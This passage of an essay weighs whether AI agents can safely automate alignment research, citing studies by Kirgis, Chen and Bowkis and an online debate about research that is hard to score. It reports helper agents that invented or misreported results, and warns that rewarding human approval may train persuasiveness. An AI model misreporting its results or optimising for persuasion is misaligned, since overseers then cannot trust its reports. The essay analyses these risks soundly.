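Kirgis and colleagues, by contrast, found no sign that their agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to support a more appealing conclusion. In five cases a helper agent invented or misreported results, but the main agent caught the problem each time. The main agents also dropped appealing claims when the evidence went against them. But they lacked the habit that Soares thinks good research requires, of noticing that an approach has failed, reconsidering what it was for and finding another way. His argument predicts that systems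 without this habit will be fairly harmless and will not do important research, which is what happened on these two questions. A simpler explanation is that the agents were not yet good enough in several respects.

Chen and colleagues' work also gives Karnofsky some support. Their agents contributed most of the methods in a respectable alignment paper, and no disaster followed. This resembles the result he proposed as a reason for Soares to move toward his view. However, people chose the failures, built the tests and wrote the rules, and the models had much more reinforcement learning than Karnofsky's ten rounds.

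These cases don't test the claim that a model can have research ability without agency. A developer could test part of it by comparing a strong mathematical system with the base model it was built from. For each of the 4,000 problems, the base model would be given the opening of a paper that states the theorem and begins a proof, with enough room to reason. The developer would count the formally verified proofs that each version produced with the same amount of computing. If the base model did nearly as well, that would be evidence that prediction alone can supply research ability. A much lower count would be harder to interpret, because the base model might have the ability but need a better prompt to show it.

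### Research that nobody can score

Chen and colleagues limit their conclusions to failures that tests can measure. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that much important alignment research can't be tested this way. Some of its tasks have no clear standard of success and are hard for people to supervise. Even if no agent was trying to sabotage the work, automated research on these tasks could look compelling and still contain systematic errors that neither the humans nor the agents notice. Developers would then be confident that a new system was safe when it wasn't.

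In an online discussion of whether AI can safely automate alignment research, the writer whose essay prompted it made a similar distinction. He called research conceptual if neither experiments nor formal proofs help much in judging it, regardless of how much abstract thought it took. By this definition, relativity was not conceptual research, because people could test its predictions. He was fairly optimistic about automating testable alignment research, since companies will want AI that does ordinary science well, but much less optimistic about automating the kind that resembles philosophy. A critic replied that even in testable research, some of an AI's findings are hard to check. If an AI points out something missing from an analysis, a person can usually confirm it, but nobody can check a report that nothing is missing in the same way.

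Training a system for results works only if somebody can score them. Otherwise, developers have to reward whatever human judges approve of, which may teach the system to be persuasive. Training a model to predict what researchers write could still help here, because it needs only text written by people with good judgment. The model will reproduce some of that judgment without anybody defining or measuring it. It will also reproduce those people's mistakes, and good text about alignment is scarce.

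A future date might not help much with these questions either. Another participant in the discussion argued that bad ideas die out in the sciences because someone can eventually gather evidence that convinces doubters, while bad ideas in philosophy can survive indefinitely, as their supporters gain positions and hire people who agree with them. If conceptual alignment research works like that, researchers in 2067 may have forty more years of arguments than today's and be no closer to agreement. A model that perfectly predicted their textbook would then reproduce whichever view's supporters held the most academic positions.
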